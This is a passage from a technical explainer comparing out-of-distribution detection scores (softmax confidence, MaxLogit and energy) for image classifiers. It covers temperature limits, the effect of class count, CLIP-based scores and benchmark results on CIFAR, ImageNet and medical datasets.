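The bound on AUROC doesn't apply to FPR95, which depends on a single threshold. Let τ be the threshold at which MaxLogit accepts 95% of ID inputs. Each input's energy score lies between M and M + log K, so the energy threshold lies between τ and τ + log K. Both detectors accept an OOD input whose M is more than log K above τ and reject one whose M is more than log K below it, so they can disagree only when M is within log K of τ.

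D often matters most for those inputs. The ID images near the threshold have the lowest maximum logits, and many of them may also have a low MSP. A few of these images can move the energy threshold while barely affecting the AUROC. For one ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50d, Shijo and colleagues report MaxLogit and energy AUROCs less than a point apart, but FPR95 values almost six points apart.

### Why the number of classes matters

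Each low logit contributes very little to the energy score, but a large classifier has many of them. Suppose input 1 has a top logit of 8 and its other logits are all 0, while input 2 has a top logit of 6 and its other logits are all 1.5. MaxLogit ranks input 1 first regardless of the number of classes, but the energy score's ranking depends on that number.

| | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
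| Energy score of input 1 | 8.00 | 8.29 |
| Energy score of input 2 | 6.10 | 8.49 |
| MSP of input 1 | 0.997 | 0.749 |
| MSP of input 2 | 0.909 | 0.083 |

The exponential of the top logit is 2,981 for input 1 and 403 for input 2. Each other class adds 1 to the sum for input 1 and 4.48 to the sum for input 2. With nine other classes, these additions total only 40 for input 2, far too little to make up the difference. With 999, they total 4,477, more than the top logit of input 1 contributes. If the individual logits stay the same, input 2 has the larger sum once the classifier reaches 742 classes.

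The two inputs in this example have different average logits, which ordinary training tends to prevent, but the effect doesn't depend on that difference. If about half of input 2's other logits were 2.18 and the rest were −2.18, the average of all 1,000 logits would be close to zero, as it is for input 1, but the energy score would still be about 8.49. Raising a logit increases its exponential more than lowering it by the same amount decreases it, so a wider spread raises the background even when the average stays the same.

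The logits other than the maximum can carry useful information. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* notes that the log-sum-exp is associative, so taking it within groups of classes and then over the results gives the same answer as taking it over all the classes at once. Suppose a classifier gives each of ten similar dog breeds a logit of 5 for a photograph of a dog. Together they contribute as much to the energy score as a single "dog" class with a logit of 7.30. MaxLogit would still be 5, and would rank the photograph below an image that gave one class a logit of 6 and all the others very low ones. If the dog is ID and the other image is OOD, energy correctly ranks the dog higher. But an unfamiliar object that produces moderate logits for hundreds of unrelated classes gets the same kind of increase, which makes its energy score misleading.

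*GEN*, a paper on detectors based on softmax outputs, tests the effect by computing the energy score from only the largest logits of six ImageNet classifiers. Using one logit gives MaxLogit, and using all 1,000 gives the usual energy score. Detection got worse as more logits were included for most of the classifiers, with ViT, a vision transformer, as the exception. The paper suggests that the smallest logits add noise, especially when there are many similar classes. However, the smallest logits have little influence on a log-sum-exp. In the example with logits of 2.18 and −2.18, the lower half supplies only about 1% of the background. The harm more likely comes from the many middling logits in the full sum.

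### The case for energy is also a case for MaxLogit

Liu and colleagues argue for energy over the MSP using two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, and one logit dominates in each. The largest logits are about 11.19 and 7.10, so MaxLogit separates the pair as well as energy does. Rounding in the published figures can't change this much. Even if the MSP of 1.0 were really 0.95, that image's largest logit would be only about 0.05 below its negative energy, and the two largest logits would still differ by more than 4.

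Their argument from training has the same limitation, because it relies on free energy being a smooth approximation of minus the correct class's logit. When that logit is much larger than the others, the energy score is close to the maximum logit M, so the argument applies equally to MaxLogit.

The result tables in the energy paper compare energy with the MSP, with other detectors such as ODIN (which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image) and with generative models, but not with MaxLogit. They therefore can't show how much of energy's advantage over the MSP comes from keeping the size of the largest logit and how much comes from adding the other classes. Guarrera and colleagues nevertheless credit the energy paper with demonstrating that all the logits together detect more OOD inputs than the largest one alone. In their own test on the same pretrained CIFAR-10 network, MaxLogit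 and energy both had an FPR95 of 35% for SVHN, against 48% for the MSP.

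## How does temperature turn one score into another?

The energy formula of Liu and colleagues contains a temperature T, which has been 1 so far. Dividing every logit by T before taking exponentials gives a whole family of energy scores and a matching family of softmax confidences:

LSE_T = T log[exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

MSP_T = exp(M/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

Dividing the logits by a temperature T widens the gaps between them when T is below 1 and narrows them when T is above 1. This can change how energy and the MSP rank inputs, but not how MaxLogit does, because dividing M by T leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. The identity relating the three scores becomes T log MSP_T = M − LSE_T, so at any one temperature MaxLogit still agrees with at least one of energy and the MSP on each pair of inputs.

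For the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, the scores change with temperature as follows.

| T | Tempered energy | Tempered energy − T log K | Tempered MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.010 | 3.317 | 0.979 |
| 1 | 4.185 | 2.799 | 0.831 |
| 10 | 15.724 | 1.861 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 1,388.045 | 1.751 | 0.251 |

The energy score grows greatly, but nearly all of the growth comes from T log K, which is the same for every input and so can't affect the ranking. The third column subtracts this term, leaving a value that falls steadily from the largest logit (4) towards the average logit (1.75) as T rises.

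### The low-temperature limit

The upper bound on energy, M + T log K, falls to M as T approaches 0, so energy becomes MaxLogit.

As the temperature T approaches 0, the MSP approaches 1 for every input with a single largest logit M, but it still ranks the inputs. The total probability of the other classes, divided by that of the top class, is the sum of exp(−(M − z_j)/T) over the other classes. At a low temperature, the term with the smallest gap M − z_j dominates this sum, so the MSP ranks inputs by the margin between the top two logits alone.

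### The high-temperature limit

When T is large, every z_k/T is small, and expanding the exponentials and the logarithm gives

LSE_T ≈ T log K + mean logit + variance/(2T)

The variance is taken over the input's own K logits. In the running example it is 2.19. At T = 10, after subtracting T log K, the formula gives 1.859 and the exact value is 1.861. As T grows, the ranking of inputs by energy approaches their ranking by mean logit.

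Substituting the expansion into the identity gives the MSP's limit:

T log MSP_T ≈ M − mean logit − variance/(2T) − T log K

At high temperatures, the MSP therefore ranks inputs by how far the largest logit is above the average. Suppose that a ten-class classifier gives input P the logits 8, 7 and eight zeros, and input Q the logits 4 and nine zeros. At T = 1, Q has the higher MSP, 0.86 against 0.73, and it also has the larger margin between its top two logits, 4 against 1. But P's largest logit is 6.5 above its average, while Q's is 3.6 above, so P must have the higher MSP once the temperature is high enough. At T = 2, P's MSP is already higher, 0.57 against 0.45, which matches the MaxLogit ranking.

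If the mean logit were the same for every input, raising the temperature would move the MSP's ranking of inputs towards MaxLogit's, and the two would eventually match exactly. It would also move the energy score's ranking away from MaxLogit's.

### Why the mean logit varies so little

The mean logit barely depends on the input, for the reason given in the earlier discussion of offsets. Gradient steps on the loss leave the average of the classes' weight vectors unchanged, while weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Each step of weight decay multiplies this average by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay strength and η is the learning rate.

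How close the average vector gets to zero depends on the training settings. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues train for 100 epochs in batches of 128, about 39,000 steps, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and averages about 0.05. Without momentum, weight decay would shrink the average vector only to about 38% of its initial size. Their momentum of 0.9 makes each step's total effect about ten times larger, so the average vector shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial size.

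The argument depends on weight decay being applied to the last layer and on every weight having the same learning rate. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, common for transformers, scale each weight's step separately, so the steps for different classes no longer cancel exactly. Without weight decay, the average vector keeps its random starting value, which is usually small.

Measured logits support a weaker version of the claim. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou et al., 2025) reports the average largest logit and the average of the other logits for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The mean logit over all ten classes can be calculated from those two numbers.

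| Images | Average largest logit | Average of the other nine | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 9.02 | −0.12 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.69 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.19 | 0.57 | 1.23 |
| Textures | 5.54 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| SVHN | 5.51 | 0.84 | 1.31 |

Across the five datasets, the mean logit varies by about 0.5 and the largest logit, M, by 3.5. The mean is nearly constant by comparison, but it isn't zero, and it is higher for every OOD dataset than for the ID images. Subtracting the mean from M therefore slightly widens the average gap between ID and OOD inputs.

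### Why a high temperature harms energy

Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1,000 for their energy detector and found that FPR95 got worse. They had thought a higher temperature might help because an earlier detector, ODIN, used one successfully. They attribute the result to predictions becoming more uniform as T rises, which makes the energy scores of ID and OOD inputs harder to distinguish.

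The limits explain why the same change in T has opposite effects on the two detectors. As T grows, M drops out of the energy score, leaving only the mean logit and a shrinking share of the variance. The variance is the useful part because it tends to be larger when one logit stands out. Suppose one input has the average CIFAR-10 logits in the table, another has the average SVHN logits, and each input's nine smaller logits are equal. The variances are then 7.5 for the CIFAR-10 input and 2.0 for the SVHN input. At T = 1,000, the variance term favours the CIFAR-10 input by less than 0.003, while the mean favours the SVHN input by 0.51.

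Liu and colleagues didn't test temperatures below 1, where energy moves towards MaxLogit. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that T = 1 is the best value, although they conclude that it is good enough to make tuning unnecessary. The effect of T = 1 also depends on the scale of a network's logits. If one classifier's logits are exactly twice another's, the first needs T = 2 to produce the same energy ranking as the second at T = 1.

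### Why a high temperature helps the MSP

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which changes the MSP in two ways. It computes the softmax at a high temperature, and it adjusts every pixel of the input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top class's probability. The detector then runs the adjusted image through the network and thresholds its tempered MSP. The adjustment tends to raise the score more for ID images than for OOD ones.

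With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0012, ODIN cut the FPR95 of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 from about 34% to 4% on crops of Tiny ImageNet images. The MSPs of a ten-class network at that temperature are all close to 0.1, but detection depends only on the order of the inputs, which now follows M minus the mean logit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* similarly explains that a large T takes the softmax score back to the logits, and that once T is large its exact value makes little difference. The survey also attributes more of ODIN's improvement to temperature than to the change to the image.

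The size of that improvement is less certain. Liang, Li and Srikant chose T and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset, although they report that the choice of tuning data seems unimportant. Zhang and colleagues instead tune on separate validation images and exclude two of the resized datasets used to test ODIN, because visible artifacts make those images too easy to detect. In the energy paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 51.04% for the MSP, 35.71% for ODIN and 33.01% for energy at T = 1. ODIN and energy could well be this close if both rank inputs mostly by M.

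OpenOOD v1.5 provides a cleaner test because it includes temperature scaling, which doesn't alter the image. This method makes a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy, and it uses a much milder temperature than ODIN. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

| OOD group | MSP | Temperature-scaled MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-OOD | 85.23% | 87.56% | 89.57% |
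| Near-OOD | 76.02% | 77.14% | 76.46% |

On far-OOD, temperature scaling moves the MSP's performance a little over halfway to MaxLogit's, as the limits suggest it should if the fitted temperature is above 1. On near-OOD, the scaled MSP beats both the plain MSP and MaxLogit. The algebra allows this because it gives the limiting rankings but doesn't determine how well the rankings at intermediate temperatures perform. A moderate temperature gives weight to several classes with high logits besides the top class, while a very low one counts only the runner-up and a very high one counts every class equally. Temperature scaling improved on the plain MSP for all four of the benchmark's ID datasets, on both near- and far-OOD, though in one case by only 0.06 points.

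### CLIP and other vision-language models

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to place each image close to its caption in a shared space. To classify images without further training, a user writes a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP scores the class by the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence. Cosine similarities can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's occupy only a small part of that range. For ImageNet photographs, figures from Liang, Hou and colleagues imply an average of about 0.31 for the best class and 0.17 for the others.

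*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), the highest softmax probability computed from these cosines, with T = 1 by default. This looks like the ordinary MSP, but CLIP normally multiplies its cosines by about 100 before the softmax, as *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) notes for one version of the model. MCM is therefore CLIP's usual softmax at a T of about 100. With 1,000 classes, the averages above correspond to an MCM score of about 0.00114 for an ImageNet photograph, barely above the minimum of 0.001. In effect, MCM ranks images by their highest cosine minus their average cosine.

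Ming and colleagues argue that softmax helps CLIP by sharpening nearly uniform similarities, but makes classifiers trained with cross-entropy more overconfident. They also prove that, if an OOD image's similarities to the classes below the top one are nearly equal, MCM has a false-positive rate no higher than that of the maximum cosine once T is large enough. But a softmax at T = 1 doesn't sharpen cosines this close together. It changes the ranking by subtracting each image's average cosine from its largest, and a cross-entropy classifier's MSP approaches the same ranking rule, applied to logits, when T is high. The contrast they draw is therefore partly due to how large T is relative to the spread of the scores.

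Removing the average can matter more for CLIP than for an ordinary classifier. The user chooses CLIP's class names after training, so weight decay has not pushed the average of the class vectors towards zero. With cosines multiplied by 100, the mean is about 17.3 for ImageNet images, 17.9 for the plants and animals of iNaturalist and 19.0 for textures, while the average maximum is 30.8, 26.5 and 28.7 respectively. Energy computed from the raw cosines at T = 1 would follow the mean and tend to rank textures above ImageNet images.

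Work on these models in 2025 often accepts MCM without testing it against other scores. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) adopts it as the standard score, citing the earlier claim that the MSP is suboptimal without a suitable temperature. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP with the MSP, MaxLogit, ODIN and energy, but computes those four scores on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so its results can't show which score suits CLIP.

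Liang, Hou and colleagues compare the scores on the same CLIP model. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then FPR95. The first two rows are averages over three OOD datasets. The last two rows use two small sets of similar classes, such as dogs in one and wolves in the other.

| ID classes | Energy | MCM | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.80% / 81.61% | 77.15% / 78.83% | 76.96% / 77.47% |
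| ImageNet-100 | 89.14% / 52.46% | 90.35% / 49.94% | 90.10% / 46.68% |
| ImageNet-10 (OOD: ImageNet-20) | 98.45% / 8.70% | 98.88% / 6.40% | 98.54% / 8.40% |
| ImageNet-20 (OOD: ImageNet-10) | 96.72% / 20.80% | 97.17% / 22.60% | 97.25% / 20.20% |

Energy has the lowest AUROC in every row but is still far better than chance, so it was probably computed from the cosines multiplied by 100, not the raw ones. MCM and MaxLogit are close. MCM has the higher AUROC in three rows, and MaxLogit has the lower FPR95 in three. MCM's small AUROC lead on ImageNet comes entirely from ImageNet-O, and MaxLogit is ahead on the other two OOD datasets. Fine-tuning may also favour MaxLogit, the simpler score. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* finds that the plain maximum similarity detects OOD images well after fine-tuning, especially when the ID classes are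 fine-grained.

Liang, Hou and colleagues propose LogitGap, the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Computed over all K classes, it equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between M and the mean logit, and that difference is the MSP's high-temperature limit. They prove that LogitGap has a false-positive rate no higher than MCM's when T exceeds 2(K − 1), or 1,998 for ImageNet. But at such temperatures the two scores rank images almost identically, so the theorem can't explain a real advantage. They recommend using only the highest logits, 200 of the 1,000 for ImageNet, which gives an AUROC of 79.23%. If MCM ran at its default temperature, most of LogitGap's gain over it must come from leaving out the other 800 logits.

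Their example of information lost in the softmax also shows this. The logits (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976) both have an MSP of 0.70. Their LogitGap scores over all three classes are also nearly equal, at 1.540 and 1.543, but their MaxLogit scores are 0.56 and 0.98.

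## How large is energy's gain over softmax confidence on different datasets?

The best-known figure for energy's advantage comes from the paper in which Liu and colleagues proposed it as a detector. They used a WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, trained to classify CIFAR-10. Replacing the MSP with the energy score lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets by 18 points but raised the average AUROC by only about one point. The logits were the same in both cases, so the same reordering of the inputs produced a much larger change in FPR95 than in AUROC.

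### The original experiments

The six OOD datasets were Textures (close-up patterns), SVHN (house numbers) and four sets of scene photographs (Places365, iSUN, and cropped and resized versions of LSUN). The same test with a CIFAR-100 classifier gave a different pattern. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for the MSP, then for energy.

| OOD dataset | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
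|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 → 52.79 | 88.50 → 85.22 | 83.29 → 79.41 | 73.34 → 76.28 |
| SVHN | 48.49 → 35.59 | 91.89 → 90.96 | 84.59 → 85.82 | 71.44 → 73.99 |
| Places365 | 59.48 → 40.14 | 88.20 → 89.89 | 82.84 → 80.56 | 73.78 → 75.44 |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80 → 8.26 | 95.65 → 98.35 | 66.54 → 35.32 | 83.79 → 93.53 |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15 → 27.58 | 91.37 → 94.24 | 82.42 → 79.47 | 75.38 → 79.23 |
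| iSUN | 56.03 → 33.68 | 89.83 → 92.62 | 82.80 → 81.04 | 75.46 → 78.91 |
| Average | 51.04 → 33.01 | 90.90 → 91.88 | 80.41 → 73.60 | 75.53 → 79.56 |

With CIFAR-10, energy lowered FPR95 on every OOD dataset but also lowered AUROC on two. With CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC on all six, but most of the improvement in FPR95 came from LSUN-Crop. Without that dataset, energy raised the average AUROC by 2.9 points and lowered the average FPR95 by only 1.9 points, from 83.2% to 81.3%, so it still accepted about four in five OOD images.

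Liu and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as one of the six OOD datasets. Energy did better than softmax confidence on all six, in both FPR95 and AUROC. The average FPR95 fell from 22.52% to 13.83%, and the average AUROC rose from 96.33% to 97.18%.

The paper's third metric is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when fewer of the inputs the detector accepts are OOD. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the MSP averaged 97.92% on this metric and energy averaged 97.83%. So energy was far ahead, slightly ahead or slightly behind, depending on the metric.

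### Why FPR95 and AUROC can disagree

The share of ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order, which is 100% minus the AUROC, is also the average false-positive rate over thresholds set at each ID input's score. The false-positive rate at a threshold is the share of OOD inputs that score above it. FPR95 is the rate at one of these thresholds, near the bottom of the ID scores.

For the CIFAR-10 classifier on Textures, this average false-positive rate was 11.50% for the MSP and 14.78% for energy. At the 95% threshold, however, the MSP accepted more of the textures (59.28%) than energy did (52.79%). Energy must therefore have accepted more textures than the MSP at stricter thresholds.

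The published figures are enough to estimate how many more OOD inputs energy accepts than the MSP at thresholds stricter than the 95% one. Looser thresholds make up 5% of the total, and at each of them a detector accepts at least its FPR95 and at most every OOD input. They contribute between 2.6 and 5 points to energy's average false-positive rate of 14.78%, and between 3.0 and 5 points to the MSP's 11.50%. Spreading the remainder over the other 95% of thresholds gives an average rate of 10.3% to 12.8% for energy and 6.8% to 9.0% for the MSP. The ranges don't overlap, so energy was worse on average over the stricter thresholds, whatever the exact shape of the curves.

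Some textures evidently had higher energy scores than many CIFAR-10 images. An operator who needs to accept 95% of familiar images would still do better with energy on this dataset. The MSP may work better for an operator who can use a stricter threshold and send the many familiar images it rejects to a human.

The same reasoning explains how FPR95 can improve by 18 points while AUROC improves by only one. If the false-positive rate fell by 18 points at every threshold that accepts more than 90% of ID images, and stayed the same elsewhere, AUROC would rise by only 1.8 points. Energy probably helps most at these loose thresholds because they fall among the lowest-scoring ID images. An ID image with two high logits has a low MSP, which lowers the MSP threshold, but it can still have a high energy score.

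AUROC and FPR95 can also disagree in the other direction, so energy is not consistently better on either metric. For the CIFAR-100 classifier on SVHN, energy raised AUROC by 2.6 points but worsened FPR95 by 1.2 points.

### Classifiers with hundreds of classes

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the MSP with MaxLogit, not energy. In a small-scale test on CIFAR-10, MaxLogit raised the average AUROC by only 0.14 points, from 90.08% to 90.22%. They also tested two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on ImageNet-1K and one on Places365, which has 365 types of scene. The AUROCs below are from the full results in the paper's appendix, with the MSP first and MaxLogit second.

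| OOD images | ImageNet-1K classifier | Places365 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% → 100% | 93% → 96% |
| Rademacher noise (every value is 1 or −1) | 89% → 98% | 89% → 93% |
| Computer-generated blobs | 80% → 79% | 72% → 98% |
| Textures | 80% → 87% | 65% → 79% |
| LSUN | 75% → 77% | not tested |
| Places365 | 79% → 83% | not tested |
| Places69 (scene types outside Places365) | not tested | 61% → 64% |
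| Published average | 85.2% → 87.2% | 76.0% → 85.8% |

In the published averages, MaxLogit gains 2.0 points over MSP on ImageNet-1K and 9.8 on Places365. However, the six MSP results for ImageNet-1K average 83.8%, not the published 85.2%, which would make the gain about 3.5 points. For Places365, more than half of the gain comes from synthetic blob images. On Places69, the OOD set most like the training images, MaxLogit gained only 3 points.

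Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the larger gains to similar classes, which split the probability for a familiar image and so lower its MSP. CIFAR-10's ten classes are fairly distinct, so the problem is smaller there.

They tested this idea with KL matching, another detector, which uses only the probabilities. It averages the softmax outputs of the validation images assigned to each class to get a typical pattern for that class, then scores a new image by how far its probabilities are from the nearest pattern. An image whose probability is split between two similar classes is no longer penalized for this if the classifier often splits probability the same way on familiar images. KL matching had an average AUROC of 88.7% on ImageNet-1K and 85.8% on Places365, at least as good as MaxLogit on both. Much of the MSP's disadvantage in these tests must therefore come from ignoring how the rest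 of the probability is distributed, and not only from discarding the size of the logits.

Later results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Zhang and colleagues found that KL matching beat the MSP on ImageNet-1K, by 0.6 points for near-OOD data and 2.4 for far-OOD data, but did worse than the MSP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

#### Several labels in one image

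The softmax does more harm when an image can have several correct labels. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with a separate yes-or-no output for each type of object. The OOD images showed 20 other categories, such as octopuses, sunflowers and croissants. MaxLogit had an AUROC of 90.3%. Applying a softmax to the logits and using the MSP lowered this by 19.6 points, because the softmax divides the probability among objects that appear together.

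The average of all the logits, which determines energy's ranking at a very high temperature, had an AUROC of 55.5% on MS-COCO and 47.9% on PASCAL VOC, a similar dataset. Both are close to the 50% expected from random guessing. This agrees with the earlier explanation of why high temperatures harm energy, although these classifiers weren't trained with a softmax.

#### Finding unfamiliar objects in street scenes

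A related experiment scored each pixel in an image separately. The networks were trained to label parts of a street scene, such as road, pavement and vehicles, and the detector had to find objects from outside the training classes. On StreetHazards, which has simulated scenes with inserted objects, MaxLogit raised AUROC from 87.7% to 89.3%. On BDD-Anomaly, which has real driving photographs with motorcycles, bicycles and trains as the unfamiliar objects, AUROC rose from 87.7% to 92.6%.

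Both scores wrongly flagged many pixels along the edges of familiar objects, but MaxLogit flagged fewer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that one class's logit rises as its neighbour's falls, so the largest logit stays high across the edge while the top class's probability dips. Energy should be even less affected, because D adds about 0.69 to the largest logit where two logits are equal and far above the rest. The experiment didn't include energy, so it didn't test this prediction.

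### All three scores on the same ResNets

Zhang and colleagues give a fairer comparison because they computed all three scores on the same networks. They trained three ResNet-18s on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For ImageNet-1K they used one existing ResNet-50. The table gives the average AUROC and, where there were three runs, the standard deviation. The highest value in each row is in bold.

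| ID dataset and OOD group | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | **88.03% ± 0.25** | 87.52% ± 0.47 | 87.58% ± 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73% ± 0.43 | 91.10% ± 0.89 | **91.21% ± 0.92** |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.27% ± 0.11 | **81.05% ± 0.07** | 80.91% ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-200, near | **83.34% ± 0.06** | 82.90% ± 0.04 | 82.50% ± 0.05 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.13% ± 0.09 | **91.11% ± 0.19** | 90.86% ± 0.21 |
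| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.02% | **76.46%** | 75.89% |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.23% | **89.57%** | 89.47% |

On CIFAR-100 far-OOD, energy had an AUROC of 79.77% ± 0.61 and the MSP had 77.76% ± 0.44. Energy had the higher far-OOD AUROC on all four ID datasets, by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on ImageNet-200, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 4.2 on ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD, it beat the MSP only on CIFAR-100, by 0.6 points, and trailed by 0.1 to 0.8 points on the other three.

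The size of the logits is a likely reason for this difference. In the CIFAR-10 measurements by Liang, Hou and colleagues, the average largest logit was much further below the ID level for far-OOD images than for near-OOD ones. The information in M that the MSP discards is therefore more useful for far-OOD images. Near-OOD images often resemble one or more known classes, so their largest logits can be almost as high as those of ID images. The MSP can still detect some of them if the classifier is unsure which class they resemble.

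MaxLogit matched or beat energy in most of these comparisons. On ImageNet-1K far-OOD, MaxLogit gained 4.34 points over the MSP and energy gained 4.24, so adding D to M contributed nothing to energy's largest gain. MaxLogit beat energy in every table row for a dataset with at least 100 classes, by up to 0.57 points on ImageNet-1K near-OOD. Energy was ahead only on CIFAR-10, by about 0.1 points.

#### Is the number of classes responsible?

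The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is fairly well controlled, since both use the same network design, training settings and far-OOD datasets. Energy's far-OOD gain rose from 0.5 points with 10 classes to 2.0 points with 100, as the explanation based on similar classes predicts. But ImageNet-200 has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, and its gain is only 0.7 points.

Energy's gains follow the classifiers' error rates more closely than the number of classes. On familiar test images, the error rates were 4.9% on CIFAR-10, 13.6% on ImageNet-200, 22.8% on CIFAR-100 and 23.8% on ImageNet-1K, and energy's far-OOD gains rise in the same order. A classifier that often confuses its known classes will give many familiar images a low MSP, whether it has 100 classes or 1,000. But four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the ImageNet-1K result comes from a larger network that other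 people trained.

### How much of the difference could be noise?

The standard deviations in the table can't simply be compared with the gaps between scores, because the scores come from the same three networks. If energy and the MSP rise and fall together from run to run, their difference will vary less than either does alone. The standard deviation of their difference must be between the difference and the sum of the two scores' standard deviations.

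For CIFAR-10 far-OOD, this puts the standard deviation of the difference between 0.49 and 1.35 points, while energy's gain is 0.48. For CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the standard deviation is between 0.21 and 0.71, and the MSP leads by 0.45. Three runs are too few to be confident of either result. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, the standard deviation is at most 0.19, so energy's gain of 0.64 is unlikely to be due to the choice of training run. The same is true of energy's loss of 0.84 on ImageNet-200 near-OOD, where the standard deviation is at most 0.11.

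On all three datasets, energy's far-OOD AUROC varied more between training runs than the MSP's did, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 it varied about twice as much. A single run is therefore a less reliable guide to energy's performance than to the MSP's. Liu and colleagues average their results over ten random batches of test images, which reduces the noise from sampling images but doesn't show how another trained network would perform.

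There is no equivalent measure for the ImageNet-1K network. A rough substitute is the spread in MSP results across seven ResNet-50 classifiers, each trained with a different form of data augmentation or none. Their AUROCs ranged from 75.8% to 77.5% on near-OOD and from 85.2% to 86.7% on far-OOD. Energy's far-OOD gain of 4.2 points is about three times the width of the far-OOD range, so it is probably real for this kind of network. Its near-OOD deficit of 0.13 points is far too small to mean much.

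### The choice of OOD images

A detector can also do well by responding to flaws in the test images. Zhang and colleagues excluded resized datasets with visible artefacts, including LSUN-Resize, one of the six datasets in the original energy tests. They kept Textures, SVHN and Places365, and added MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

On those three retained datasets, the original CIFAR-10 results reverse the AUROC comparison, with the MSP averaging 89.5% and energy 88.7%. Energy's gain in the published average came from iSUN and the two LSUN datasets, where it was 2.8 points ahead. Its FPR95 advantage is smaller on the three retained datasets but remains, with energy averaging 42.8% and the MSP 55.8%.

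The CIFAR-100 result holds up better than the CIFAR-10 result, where even the direction of the AUROC difference is uncertain. On the same three datasets, energy's average AUROC gain for CIFAR-100 was 2.4 points in the original tests. Zhang and colleagues found a gain of 2.0 points on their far-OOD group, using a different network and one more dataset.

Other datasets can be unfair to one score. ImageNet-O, a popular OOD test set, contains images selected because a ResNet-50 with an MSP detector wrongly classified them as in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues point out that this biases comparisons. Energy or MaxLogit may look better than the MSP partly because the images were selected using the MSP's errors.

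Some supposed OOD images also show known classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 for the CIFAR benchmarks. A detector is right to accept these images, but doing so would be scored as a mistake if they stayed in the test set.

The choice of which images count as in-distribution (ID) can affect AUROC more than the choice of score. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, corrupted and unusually styled pictures of known classes to the ImageNet-1K ID test set, the MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD. Both drops are much larger than any gap between the three scores on the standard ImageNet-1K test.

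### Medical images

Results on ordinary photographs may not apply to specialist images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on three medical tasks. The MIDOG classifier labels microscope images as dividing cells, lookalikes or neither. The PhaKIR classifier identifies which of six surgical instruments, if any, is visible in a video frame from a gallbladder operation. The OASIS-3 classifier uses brain scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. The table gives AUROCs.

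| ID dataset and OOD group | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG, near | 55.90% | 56.58% | 56.85% |
| MIDOG, far | 80.91% | 82.98% | 84.45% |
| PhaKIR, near | 50.16% | 40.17% | 40.18% |
| PhaKIR, far | 32.51% | 34.33% | 34.34% |
| OASIS-3, near | 53.50% | 49.47% | 49.39% |
| OASIS-3, far | 78.45% | 69.73% | 69.65% |

Energy was ahead of the MSP on both MIDOG groups but about ten points behind on PhaKIR near-OOD and nine behind on OASIS-3 far-OOD. Averaged over the three near-OOD groups, the MSP had an AUROC of 53.2% and energy 48.8%, so neither was useful. The MSP ranked 17th of the 24 detectors on this average, and energy ranked 22nd. Several detectors that use the network's internal features did much better. One, which compares an image's features with those of its nearest training images, averaged 71.6%.

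#### Confident mistakes on surgical instruments

The worst PhaKIR result was on a dataset of robotic instruments filmed during kidney operations on pigs. MSP had an AUROC of 34.6% and energy had 14.4%, so a random OOD frame had a higher energy score than a random familiar frame about 86% of the time.

Gutbrod and colleagues traced the problem to one class, the grasper. The classifier's average confidence was 94% when it labelled the robotic instruments as graspers, compared with 79% when it gave familiar frames that label. In the network's feature space, most of the unfamiliar frames lay close to the grasper images.

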